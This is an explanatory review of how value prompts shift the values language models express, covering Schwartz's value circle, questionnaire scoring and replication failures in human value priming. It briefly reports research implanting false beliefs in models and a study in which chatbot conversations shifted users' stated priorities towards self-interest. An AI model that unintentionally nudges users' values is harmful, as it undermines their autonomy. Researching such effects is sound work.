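# How Durable and How Deep Are Prompt-Induced Value Shifts in Language Models?

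## What is a prompt-induced value shift, and how can its durability and depth be tested?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A prompt-induced value shift is a change in the values the model expresses, caused by an instruction added to its input rather than by further training. The instruction can be as short as "you greatly value tradition". Researchers use value prompts, which tell a model to hold or prioritise a named value, to simulate people with different outlooks. Developers can use them to adapt one model to many kinds of user.

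*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) gives language models a money game from psychology that can illustrate a prompt-induced value shift. The player receives 15 shekels and either keeps them or gives them up. If the player gives them up, an anonymous partner gets 15 shekels and a cause of the player's choice gets another 15. The following answers are hypothetical. With no value prompt, a model might answer that it would give, since 30 shekels do more good than 15. If the question were preceded by "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and a line about status and control over resources, the same model might keep the money because money buys influence. If the prompt instead named benevolence, with a line about the welfare of people one sees often, the model might give again, but mention the partner's needs.

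In this example the power prompt reversed the choice. The benevolence prompt changed only the reasons, because the model was giving already. So a shift exists only relative to a baseline, which is what the same model does with no value prompt, and a yes-or-no choice can hide a shift that a finer scale would catch. (Players of the original game also rate their likely choice from 1 to 7.) One answer proves little in any case, because models usually pick their words partly at random; Yehudai and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times. The quantity of interest is a difference between averages:

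shift in a value = mean score with the prompt − mean score without it

Here, "value" means a pattern in what a model says and chooses. This definition does not require any claim about internal psychological states, and Yehudai and colleagues explicitly make none.

### How a prompt reaches the model

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Software cuts the input text into tokens (words or parts of words). The model combines these tokens with its weights to compute a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The context window is the stretch of text the model can process at once. In an ordinary chat, it holds the instructions and the whole conversation so far.

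Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe how a language model acquires a character in two stages. First, training on a large body of text gives the model the ability to play many characters by predicting what each might say. Then, in post-training, developers teach it to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, using curated example conversations, rewards based on human feedback and written specifications of good conduct. This becomes the default persona, the character the model shows when no one has assigned it another. A baseline measurement therefore captures this trained character and its leanings, which are not neutral, and a value prompt either opposes or reinforces those leanings.

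Prompts come in labelled messages. According to OpenAI (2024), developer messages (formerly "system" messages) come from whoever builds the application, user messages come mainly from the person using it, and assistant messages are the model's own output. A system prompt is the text a developer places before the conversation, and models are trained to give it more weight than user messages. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the "Chain of Command" at the core of the company's rules for model behaviour as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

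Studies differ in where they put the value prompt and how they word it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses system prompts built on five templates. One asks the model to play a person who rates the value 6 out of 6, and another shows a survey question with "strongly agree" already filled in. Yehudai and colleagues put their prompt directly before each task. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) adds a clause to the instructions of a questionnaire, telling the model to answer as a person who cares about, say, obeying rules and laws. Several of these wordings assign a persona (a character or set of traits to adopt) along with the value, which makes it hard to tell whether the persona or the value caused any shift.

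None of these prompts touches the weights. They change the activations, and only while the model is processing text that includes them or follows from them. Once a conversation ends, the model that meets the next user is numerically the same model as before. Any lasting influence must therefore travel through text that is still in the context window. (Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but those notes are context too.)

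That text includes the model's own earlier replies. Suppose a model with a power prompt has written five answers praising status and control. If the prompt is then deleted but the answers remain, the model is continuing a transcript in which its own turns sound like someone who loves power, so it is reasonable for it to predict more of the same. Yehudai and colleagues tested a similar condition, in which the model saw a values questionnaire already filled in by a value-prompted model but no instruction about what to value.

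### The Schwartz circle and its questionnaire

Showing that a value has shifted requires a list of values and a way to score them. Research on value prompts relies heavily on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats values as goals that people need in order to meet three universal requirements: the needs of the body, coordination with others, and the survival of the group. His original theory identifies ten values and arranges them in a circle. The table follows that order, so the last row is a neighbour of the first.

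| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
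| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are compatible, and one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, so pursuing one makes it harder to pursue the other. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience, since Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, and a later version of the theory divides it into nineteen values.

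The circle can be used to predict how a prompt will affect values it doesn't mention. If a benevolence prompt produces anything like a human value profile, scores for universalism should rise with benevolence, scores for power and achievement should fall, and scores for values about 90 degrees away on the circle should hardly change. A model that raised its benevolence score and left the other nine unchanged would have followed the instruction exactly, but its profile would be unusual for a person.

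Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It works indirectly, by having respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One benevolence item describes someone who thinks it important to look after those close to them. Yehudai and colleagues used a 40-item version; a revised version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen narrower values. Rozen and colleagues gave their models all 57 items in one context window, so that every answer could draw on the same conversation. They then subtracted each conversation's average rating from its value scores, which is standard practice with people. Without that step, a respondent who rates everything highly would seem to hold every value more strongly, but what matters is how they prioritize the values relative to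 each other.

Schwartz used portraits because people can recognise their own values in a comparison even if they have never put them into words. This may not carry over to a language model, since "like me" could refer to the default persona, to the imagined person in the prompt, or to nothing stable at all. The test also risks being circular. If a benevolence prompt mentions the welfare of people close by, and the item that follows is about looking after people close by, the test may show little more than whether the model can match two similar sentences. Rozen and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the wording of their prompts from a different questionnaire.

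Answers of this kind are self-reports, meaning what a model says when asked about its own values or traits. Behaviour is what it does in a task, such as the advice it gives or the way it divides a budget. Published tests do not always use the labels this way. In one of the "behaviour" measures that Yehudai and colleagues used, respondents state how often they did various things over the past year, but a language model has no past year to report on. The money game is closer to behaviour, though it involves no real money and the model only states a choice.

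### The tests of a shift

Suppose a developer builds a household-budget assistant and writes in the system prompt that the assistant greatly values security. Six tests apply to the resulting value shift, which can do well on some and badly on others.

The simplest test is for persistence. Researchers leave the prompt in place, continue the conversation for forty messages about rent and groceries, and measure the assistant's priorities again. The right comparison is with an unprompted model at message forty, because that model may also change over a long conversation. If researchers compared the result with message one instead, they would attribute that change to the prompt. Change over a conversation is called drift when the instructions stay the same.

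Carry-over is influence that remains after the prompt is removed. If the developer deletes the line about security and starts an empty conversation, there should be no carry-over, because the weights never changed and the text is no longer there. The informative test is to remove the prompt but keep the earlier replies. Carry-over is a sign of durability, but a developer who wants to switch values cleanly between users would consider it a fault.

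Transfer is the intended effect on behaviour. For example, if a user asks what to do with an unexpected bonus and never mentions values, we can test whether the assistant's advice leans further towards savings and insurance than it would have without the prompt. The value must be relevant to the task, which is easier to get wrong than it looks. In the money game, the partner is an anonymous stranger, but benevolence in Schwartz's sense concerns people one deals with often. A benevolence-prompted model that kept the shekels would therefore not obviously have failed, and universalism would have been the fairer prompt.

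A value shift is confined if it has no spillover, meaning effects on choices the value should not influence. The prompted assistant should translate a recipe or add up a column of figures just as the unprompted model would. A security prompt would clearly have spillover if it made the assistant worse at arithmetic or harsher about foreigners. A lower score for stimulation would not count as spillover, because the theory behind the circle predicts it.

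Resistance to pressure is the degree to which a prompted value persists when a user challenges it. The user might argue that caution is cowardice, ask what the assistant "really" thinks, or order it to forget about security. Giving way to a bad argument suggests that the value is weakly held. But a model that follows an instruction from someone entitled to change the setting is being obedient, and refusing would be a different problem. A fair test therefore has to specify who is applying the pressure and what authority they have.

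The test of internal reach is whether the prompted model's activations resemble those of a model expressing the same value unprompted. A change in activations alone is not evidence of internal reach, because the model computes them from the text and so every prompt changes them.

A shift could pass one test and fail another. The budget assistant might rate security at 6 in both the first message and the fortieth, yet recommend the same investments it would have recommended with no prompt. Its shift would persist in self-report but not transfer to its advice. Another model might steer every user towards savings bonds, which shows transfer, but drop that approach at the first objection, so its shift fails under pressure. A questionnaire given at the start could not reveal this difference between the two assistants.

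### Three meanings of "deep"

People who call a value shift shallow can mean three things. They may mean that it is narrow, so the value appears in what the model says about itself but not in its work. They may mean that it is weak, so the value guides the model's work only until someone pushes against it. Or they may mean that the model behaves correctly, but through an internal process closer to following an instruction than to holding the value.

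Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, drew nearly the same distinctions for facts. They tested how deeply a model believes a false statement implanted through a prompt or through finetuning (further training, which does change the weights), and measured generality, robustness and internal representations. For generality, they give the example of the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. A model that believes this should not only repeat the number but also use it when writing code for a smart oven. To test robustness, they told models to scrutinise their own beliefs and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To examine internal representations, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to check whether the model represented the implanted claim as it represents true statements.

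The scheme transfers to values fairly well, except that values lack an obvious standard of comparison. An implanted fact can be compared with what the model learned in ordinary training and treats as true, but there is no true answer to how much one should value tradition. The nearest substitute is Han and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic values, which a model expresses because of its training, and prompted values, which it expresses because of an instruction. By that standard, a prompted value is deep to the extent that it works the same way as an intrinsic one. One way to compare the two is with value vectors, which are directions in the activations that separate responses expressing a value from responses that do not.

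Breadth also conflicts with confinement, because a value that affects everything a model does will eventually affect something it shouldn't. A developer therefore cannot simply aim for maximum depth.

Psychologists distinguish changing a person's values from temporarily activating values the person already has. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues studied both in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. They used feedback that made people dissatisfied with how well they lived up to a value to study change, and priming to study activation. Priming exposes a person to a cue, usually without saying why, in order to influence a later response. A value prompt resembles priming in that it leaves the underlying system unchanged, but it is an explicit instruction to a system trained to follow instructions. A strong immediate response is therefore weaker evidence of a changed value than it might be in a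 person who didn't know what the experimenter wanted.

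## How fragile is value priming in people?

Psychologists have good evidence that a prime can change how quickly people recognise a word, and much weaker evidence that it can change what people do. The effect on word recognition is called semantic priming. In a typical experiment, people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "airplane". *On the psychology of environmental preferences* explains this with spreading activation, a theory that related concepts are linked in memory and that activity in one spreads to the others.

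Social priming is the claim that this activity also spreads into behaviour. It predicts, for example, that people who read words about old age will walk more slowly, because the words bring the idea of slowness to mind. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) gives another well-known example, in which people primed with "professor" did 13 percent better on a trivia test than those primed with "soccer hooligans". The evidence for semantic priming doesn't settle whether such effects are real, because someone can have the idea of helping in mind without helping anyone.

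Value priming is one of the disputed kinds of priming. Researchers expose people to words such as "helpful" or "ambitious", then look for a change in behaviour that serves the primed value or in how people rate its importance.

### The Cardiff experiments

In 2009, Maio and colleagues used priming to test the Schwartz circle. Priming a value should increase behaviour that serves it and decrease behaviour that serves the value opposite it on the circle.

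Their clearest test compared the effects of priming achievement and benevolence. They recruited 112 students at Cardiff University and later dropped five who had become suspicious. The students memorised tables of words, supposedly as a memory task. One group saw achievement words such as "ambitious" and "successful", another saw benevolence words such as "forgiving" and "helpful", and a control group saw kinds of food. To measure achievement, the researcher gave each student five minutes to find up to 24 words in a grid of letters. To measure benevolence, he said he had run out of money and asked whether the student would take part in future experiments unpaid, for anything from ten minutes to two hours.

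Students primed with achievement found more words than the control group and volunteered less time. Students primed with benevolence volunteered more time and found fewer words, though the drop in words narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the prime did nothing, and psychologists usually call a result significant only if it is below 0.05. The main effects were very large, judging by the published averages, with the achievement prime raising puzzle scores by about one standard deviation and the benevolence prime raising volunteering by about 1.2 standard deviations.

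Three more experiments used values from the other axis of the circle, which runs from conservation to openness to change.

| Students | Behaviour measured | Conservation prime | Control | Openness prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | Denying bad traits, compared with the average student | 109.6 (tradition) | 116.6 | 121.4 (stimulation) |
| 58 | Cleaning up early after using a leaky pen and sticky crayons, scored 1 to 4 | 3.21 (security) | 2.84 | 2.30 (self-direction) |
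| 60 | Share of unknown quiz answers the student asked to learn | 0.24 (security) | 0.36 | 0.46 (self-direction) |

The control group fell in the middle every time, as the circle predicts. But in the cleaning and quiz experiments, only the gap between the two primed groups was clearly significant. Compared with the control group, the security prime did not reliably increase cleaning (p = 0.24) and the self-direction prime did not reliably increase curiosity (p = 0.18). In the experiment on traits, the primes affected how much students denied bad traits but not how much they claimed good ones. Maio and colleagues also concede that the behaviours could express values other than the ones they had in mind, and the link between wiping one's hands and caring about national security is not obvious.

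They attribute the nonsignificant comparisons to modest effects, some of which will miss significance in any large set of experiments. That is reasonable, but the cleaning and quiz experiments were also small, which makes their positive results harder to trust. With about 20 people in each group, a difference between two groups must be roughly 0.63 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.35, an experiment of that size could reach significance only when chance exaggerated the effect.

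### Later tests of value primes

The word-search measure came from a 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues, who reported that achievement words improve performance. Harris, Coburn and colleagues tried to replicate that study directly. In their first experiment, with 98 people, the achievement words had no effect, and the group averages differed in the opposite direction from the original.

Maio and colleagues had also cited an earlier finding that reminders of money make people less helpful. It seemed to support the circle, because wealth and helpfulness lie on opposite sides of it. But Discover's *Social Priming* describes four large experiments in which Rohrer, Pashler and Harris repeated earlier money-priming experiments and found no effect. Their results cast doubt on money priming generally, though not on the helpfulness result in particular. A sensible theory can make a weak finding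 look plausible, so a priming result's fit with the circle is not much evidence that the result is real.

The most direct evidence comes from *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations*. Researchers pre-register a study by filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, which makes it harder to search afterwards for an analysis that happens to show an effect. The two experiments applied several established priming methods, one in a large online sample and the other in a general population sample. Neither produced strong and consistent effects on people's values, behaviour or intentions.

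In these experiments, as in earlier research, people who cared more about a value tended to choose accordingly, but the primes did not reliably change either the value or the choice. The primes' failure therefore cannot be explained simply by the researchers having picked choices unrelated to values. The correlation between values and choices cannot show that values cause behaviour, which a successful prime could have helped test. These experiments tested priming methods in general and did not closely copy the Cardiff ones, so there is a small chance that the Cardiff procedure works for some reason specific to it. They are still stronger evidence than the Cardiff results because of their planning and the size of the online sample.

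In *Subliminal influence on generosity*, Johannesson, Stephan and colleagues flashed words connected with universalism for 17 milliseconds before people made real donations to charity. The words increased donations by about 10 to 17 percent among people who already held strong universalism values. Researchers can divide a sample in many ways, so an effect in a subgroup needs replication before it counts as strong evidence. If the effect is real, the prime probably activated a value these people already had, and it would not give that value to someone who lacked it.

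### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

A single experiment can mislead in either direction, so psychologists also combine many of them in a meta-analysis, which computes an average effect. They usually report it as d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A more intuitive version is the chance that a randomly chosen primed person outscores a randomly chosen unprimed one. If both groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, then

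chance = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With no effect, the chance is 50 percent. At d = 0.35, it is about 60 percent.

In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues averaged 352 effects of word primes on behaviour. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found nearly the same average, d = 0.37, across 862 effects from 351 studies. They included primes that name a behaviour, such as "achieve", and primes that don't, such as "God" or a picture of banknotes. The average was similar for both kinds and remained stable under several adjustments for missing studies. They concluded that priming is real.

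The main worry about such averages is publication bias. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers often leave the rest unpublished. If twenty teams each run a small experiment on a prime that does nothing, one of them will probably get a significant result by luck. If only that team publishes, a meta-analysis will show a convincing effect. The 2022 version of *Priming Behavior* quotes the psychologist Daniël Lakens making this complaint about Weingarten's analysis, whose methods for detecting bias he considered outdated. Dai's team used newer methods partly to answer such criticism.

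Old-age priming is an example of a literature that started with an exaggerated effect. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported effects on walking speed of d = 1.04 and 0.79 in 1996, in two experiments with 30 people each. Two years later, another team made the same comparison and found effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Yet the original finding remained central to the field until a better-known replication failed in 2012.

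Statisticians try to correct for publication bias by looking at the pattern of published effects. Small studies have large standard errors, meaning that their estimates are imprecise, so they need large effects to reach significance. If journals filter out the rest, the least precise studies will show the largest effects. One correction fits a line to this relationship:

observed effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

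The slope b₁ measures the bias. The intercept b₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, would find.

van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, applied this correction to 92 studies of religious priming. The slope was 1.98, a sign of heavy bias, and the intercept was −0.002, so nothing was left of the effect. They then applied a Bayesian correction to the same studies. This method weighs several possible accounts of how results went missing, and it gave strong evidence for a real effect of about 0.3. Most of the team preferred the Bayesian method. But they accepted that nobody knows the true extent of the bias, and therefore nobody can say which correction is right. They recommended large pre-registered replications instead.

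*Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (McCarthy et al., 2018) reports 26 replications of a hostility priming experiment, with 7,373 participants in total. In the original experiment, people unscrambled sentences that mostly described hostile acts and then rated a man who behaved ambiguously. They judged him about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who had unscrambled mostly neutral sentences. Across the replications, the difference was less than a tenth of a point.

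Mac Giolla and colleagues gathered 70 close replications, which tried to follow the original methods as exactly as possible. They covered 49 findings and more than 30,000 participants, about ten times as many as the original studies had. Of the 18 replications with at least one original author on the team, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 run by independent teams did. The table compares the averages with Dai's.

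| Evidence | d | Chance that a primed person outscores an unprimed one |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies reviewed by Mac Giolla and colleagues | 0.72 | 69% |
| Replications with an original author | 0.40 | 61% |
| Meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues | 0.37 | 60% |
| Replications by independent teams | 0.002 | 50% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the independent replications runs from −0.03 to 0.03, which rules out an average effect close to the one Dai's team reported. The two reviews can be reconciled if much of the literature Dai's team summarised is biased in ways their corrections could not remove. Mac Giolla and colleagues argue roughly this, noting that every correction depends on unknown facts about how researchers behaved.

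### The appeal to hidden context

Defenders of social priming reply that its effects are subtle and depend on context. A word that suggests modesty to students in one country may suggest something else in another, or may lose that association within ten years. An exact replication could therefore fail to create the same state of mind. On this view, a failed replication reveals a condition the effect depends on, and the original finding may still be true.

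Differences in context can certainly make one replication fail, or several, but they are a much less convincing explanation for 52 failures in a row. If context made priming work in some laboratories and not in others, the results would also vary more than chance predicts. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that sampling error accounted for practically all of the variation between independent replications, which looks far more like a uniform absence of effect. And if defenders can blame every failure on some unspecified feature of the setting, no experiment could count against the theory. They would need to say in advance which conditions matter, so that other researchers could recreate them.

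Another defence is that the original researchers had a special skill for running these experiments. More than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. Only one of the 27 pre-registered replications succeeded, which hints that selective reporting may explain the original results. Mac Giolla and colleagues also mention a published exchange involving Ap Dijksterhuis, who ran the "professor" experiment, as suggesting that researchers in the field often left out results when a predicted effect failed to appear. Scientific American had earlier reported Dijksterhuis's view that social psychology needed more rigour in future experiments, but that focusing on a single phenomenon would not solve the problem.

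A better objection is that sceptics may have chosen to replicate the findings that looked weakest, and independent teams tested only 35 of the 49 findings. The review therefore cannot show that every social prime fails, and it wasn't designed to assess value priming specifically. Mac Giolla and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the burden of proof now lies with people who believe in the effects. The two pre-registered studies of value priming support the same conclusion.

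### How long could a shift last?

Carter, Ferguson and Hassin made the boldest claim about duration in 2011, when they reported that a single exposure to the American flag moved people towards the Republican Party for up to eight months. During the 2008 presidential campaign, they showed some participants a small flag in the corner of an online survey. They reported that these people leaned further towards the Republicans than participants who saw no flag, both at the time and in later follow-ups.

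The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological experiments at 36 sites with more than 6,000 participants, included a second flag experiment from the same 2011 paper. Participants looked at photographs, some of which contained flags, and then answered political questions. The flags had practically no effect. This replication measured attitudes straight after the exposure, so it did not test the eight-month claim. But it makes that claim hard to believe, because an effect that lasts eight months would normally be present at the start. The original researchers later argued that flag priming had been real and had weakened over the years. This is a version of the appeal to context, but a more useful one than most because it identifies a condition that changed.

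An eight-month shift would also be surprising because people's values are usually stable. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* compared the same people's values at two points during the pandemic. Average changes in the four broad groups of values ranged from −0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations, and people mostly kept their positions relative to one another, with correlations over time between 0.71 and 0.78. A small picture of a flag seems unlikely to change people's values more than the pandemic did.

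*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments on changing values, suggests that values are this stable because people see their values as desirable and are satisfied with them, so they have little motive to revise them.

Milton Rokeach's method of value self-confrontation uses feedback to disturb that satisfaction. People who feel they fall short on a value can relieve the discomfort by reordering their priorities. Unlike priming, this method makes people examine their own values against a standard.

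Maio and colleagues used a version of it with 175 Cardiff students. Each student ranked 16 values. A control group then did an unrelated memory task, while everyone else saw an invented ranking that was supposedly the average for students at the university. For one group, the invented ranking put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace at the top. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a flattering account of people with such priorities, and explained in writing why their fellow students might hold them. Finally, they ranked 16 other values, so that nobody could copy the list.

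Values related to the promoted ones rose by 2.3 to 2.7 places on average, and values on the opposite side of the circle fell by 1.8 to 2.6. Values at right angles to the promoted ones moved no more than in the control group. In a ranking, some values must fall when others rise, but they need not be the opposite ones, so the pattern is good evidence for the circle. It is weaker evidence of a deep change, because the students had just learned what their peers supposedly admired, and some may have moved towards the group without reconsidering their values much. They also did the second ranking only minutes later.

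For longer periods, Maio and colleagues cite Rokeach's own work, in which changes persisted over six months. They add that other researchers have used self-confrontation to shift attitudes and behaviour that people often regard as resistant to change. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv designed a 30-minute exercise to strengthen benevolence and could still detect its effects four weeks later. Mac Giolla's review covered only incidental exposure to cues, so its findings don't apply to these methods. This means independent teams have not refuted self-confrontation as they have many primes, but the lack of a refutation is not evidence that the six-month result would replicate today.

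The longer-lasting effects seem to differ from priming in that people did some work on their own priorities and knew that values were the subject. The subject of a value prompt is also explicit.

### Talking to a language model

A conversation with a language model can also shift people's priorities without mentioning values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested this in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), a pre-registered experiment with 200 adults in the United States.

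In each of three rounds, every participant read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered 19 items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with different items each time. All the dilemmas involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

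The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The system prompt instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner" and prohibited it from recommending a decision. It named no values. The remaining 50 people read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used a model in the third round.

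Rahman and colleagues scored personal focus as the weight people gave to openness and self-enhancement minus the weight they gave to conservation and self-transcendence. The table shows each group's shift towards personal focus since the first round, minus the shift among people who only read.

| Model | Extra shift after the conversation (scale points) | d |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
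| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, and people did not report caring much less about others. Their opinion of the model did not predict how much their scores shifted, so liking or trusting it doesn't seem to explain the effect.

By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. The shift had largely gone after one more short task. These figures may slightly overstate how much it faded, because roughly a third of the narrowing came from the reading group, which drifted 0.11 points towards personal focus, while the conversation groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The third round also introduced a new dilemma, so the design can't show whether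 the shift faded with time or was tied to the topic of the conversation.

The immediate effect is better supported than most priming results, because Rahman and colleagues planned the analysis in advance and found a shift in the same direction with all three models. But the three comparisons are not independent because they use the same 50 readers. Conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so some of the shift may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. No other team has yet repeated the experiment. The questionnaire measures what people say is important, which may differ from what they would do.

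Influence from a chatbot does not always fade this fast. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues, who prompted a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Five-minute chats with it shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Teng's chatbot argued for a position on a particular question, whereas Rahman's models only helped people think. The studies also measured different things. People can remember and repeat a verdict on one moral question, but they had to state their priorities afresh each time they took the questionnaire.

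## How strongly does a prompt change the values a model states?

A value prompt immediately changes a model's questionnaire answers, and the change is larger than any that priming has reliably produced in people. The shift is harder to interpret, because the prompt has told the model what to express.

Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers within one conversation fit together as the Schwartz circle predicts for people. They gave a values questionnaire to six models, 300 times with each of five prompts, and compared the correlations between values in the models' answers with those in the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

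Rozen's team made the comparison using multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that plots each value as a point on a flat map and puts values whose scores rise and fall together close to each other. Human answers produce a rough circle. The team laid each model's map over the human one and added up the squared distances between matching points, so 0 would be a perfect match. The table shows averages for runs at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is).

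| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Average distance from the human map | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.57 |
| Generated persona | A short character sketch written by the model | 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value | Something the person cares about | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.22 |

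The basic prompt's poor result is only weak evidence against it. The human circle comes from differences between people, whereas 300 runs of one prompt resemble one person taking the same test 300 times, which leaves little variation to correlate. The name, demographic and persona prompts are a fairer comparison because they create different respondents. Value prompts did better than these on average, but not for every model. For Gemma 2 27B, the demographic prompt came slightly closer to the human map than the value prompt (0.15 against 0.17), and GPT-4 did as well with a generated persona as with a value prompt.

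The prompt named only one value, but in five of the six models, scores for the other values fell steadily with their distance from it around the circle. The models must therefore have learned something about how people's values go together.

### Seven models and five million questions

Yehudai and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test, with seven models, seven psychological tests and more than five million questions. They used one prompt for each of the ten values and took the descriptions from Schwartz's definitions.

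The study began with yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality, 50 for each attitude or trait. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement values produced more agreement with conservative politics than prompts for self-transcendence and openness to change did, which matches research on people.

They then gave the models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and computed similarity to the human circle much as Rozen's team had. Each run yields ten value scores. From many runs they calculated how strongly each pair of values correlates, and multidimensional scaling turned those correlations into a map. A procedure called Procrustes analysis shifted, rotated and resized the model's map until it lay as close as possible to the human one. The mismatch that remained, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the disparity:

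similarity = 1 − disparity

Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending partly on how the researchers mixed their simulated population. The best mixture used the model's unprompted answers to represent people with no single dominant value, who are up to 53 percent of people. It averaged 0.83, compared with 0.79 when all ten value prompts had equal weight. Bigger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.80 at most, while the older Mixtral-8x7B reached 0.88.

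These scores are good evidence that value prompts produce a human-like pattern, but they don't measure the size of the shift. Correlations don't depend on how large the changes are, and Procrustes analysis also resizes the map. A model whose ratings moved by half a point could score as well as one whose ratings moved by three points, if both sets of ratings moved in the same pattern.

Yehudai's team also checked whether prompted values correlated with the same behaviours as values do in people. For each test, they calculated the correlations between the ten values and the behaviours, then correlated these with the human figures. This second correlation averaged 0.78 for the money game and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for charitable donations and 0.39 for helping others.

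Three of the five tests rely on self-reports or hypothetical choices rather than observed behaviour. The helping test asks respondents how often they share or comfort people, the donation test asks how likely they would be to give, and the third is a personality inventory. Their results therefore show that a model's statements about its values agree with its statements about what it does. Some of the human data used for comparison is also limited. The figures for the money game come from 46 business students in Israel.

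### How much do stated values vary without a value prompt?

To judge the size of a shift, we need to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, by Hyland, Newsham and Prince, measured this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At a temperature of 1, the score for a value had an average standard deviation of 0.53 points from run to run, on a six-point scale. The standard deviation was 0.41 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at 1.5. Averaging over 300 runs per condition removes most of this variation.

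The test format mattered more. Societal security averaged 1.71 when the researchers sent each item separately, 2.79 when they sent all 57 items together, and 4.28 when they asked them one after another in a single conversation. A researcher who changed the format between the baseline and the prompted condition could therefore report a shift of more than two points that the value prompt did not cause.

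Hyland and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers to items about the same value agreed with each other. The answers agreed when the items were sent in one request but not when each was sent separately, and the team concluded that a model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values. That conclusion doesn't follow, because their measure is based on whether answers rise and fall together from run to run. Separate requests share no text, so random variation in one answer can't be related to random variation in another, and the measure would be near zero however stable the model's values were.

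Some models answer the same question much less consistently than others. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models the same 40 questions ten times each. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every question, Llama-3-8B on 77.5 percent of them, Qwen2.5-7B on 52.5 percent, and Mistral-7B on none. Even a single move from 4 to 5 counted as a change. But after small changes to the prompt, Mistral's answers matched its original ones only about a fifth of the time. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found similar sensitivity to wording in three common methods of measuring a model's values.

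Newer models also express different priorities when the type of question changes. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) compared ten models' questionnaire answers with what they wrote about concrete dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol. Relative to the other values, conformity was about one point lower in the dilemmas than in the questionnaires, and tradition was 0.78 points higher.

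### The size of the shift

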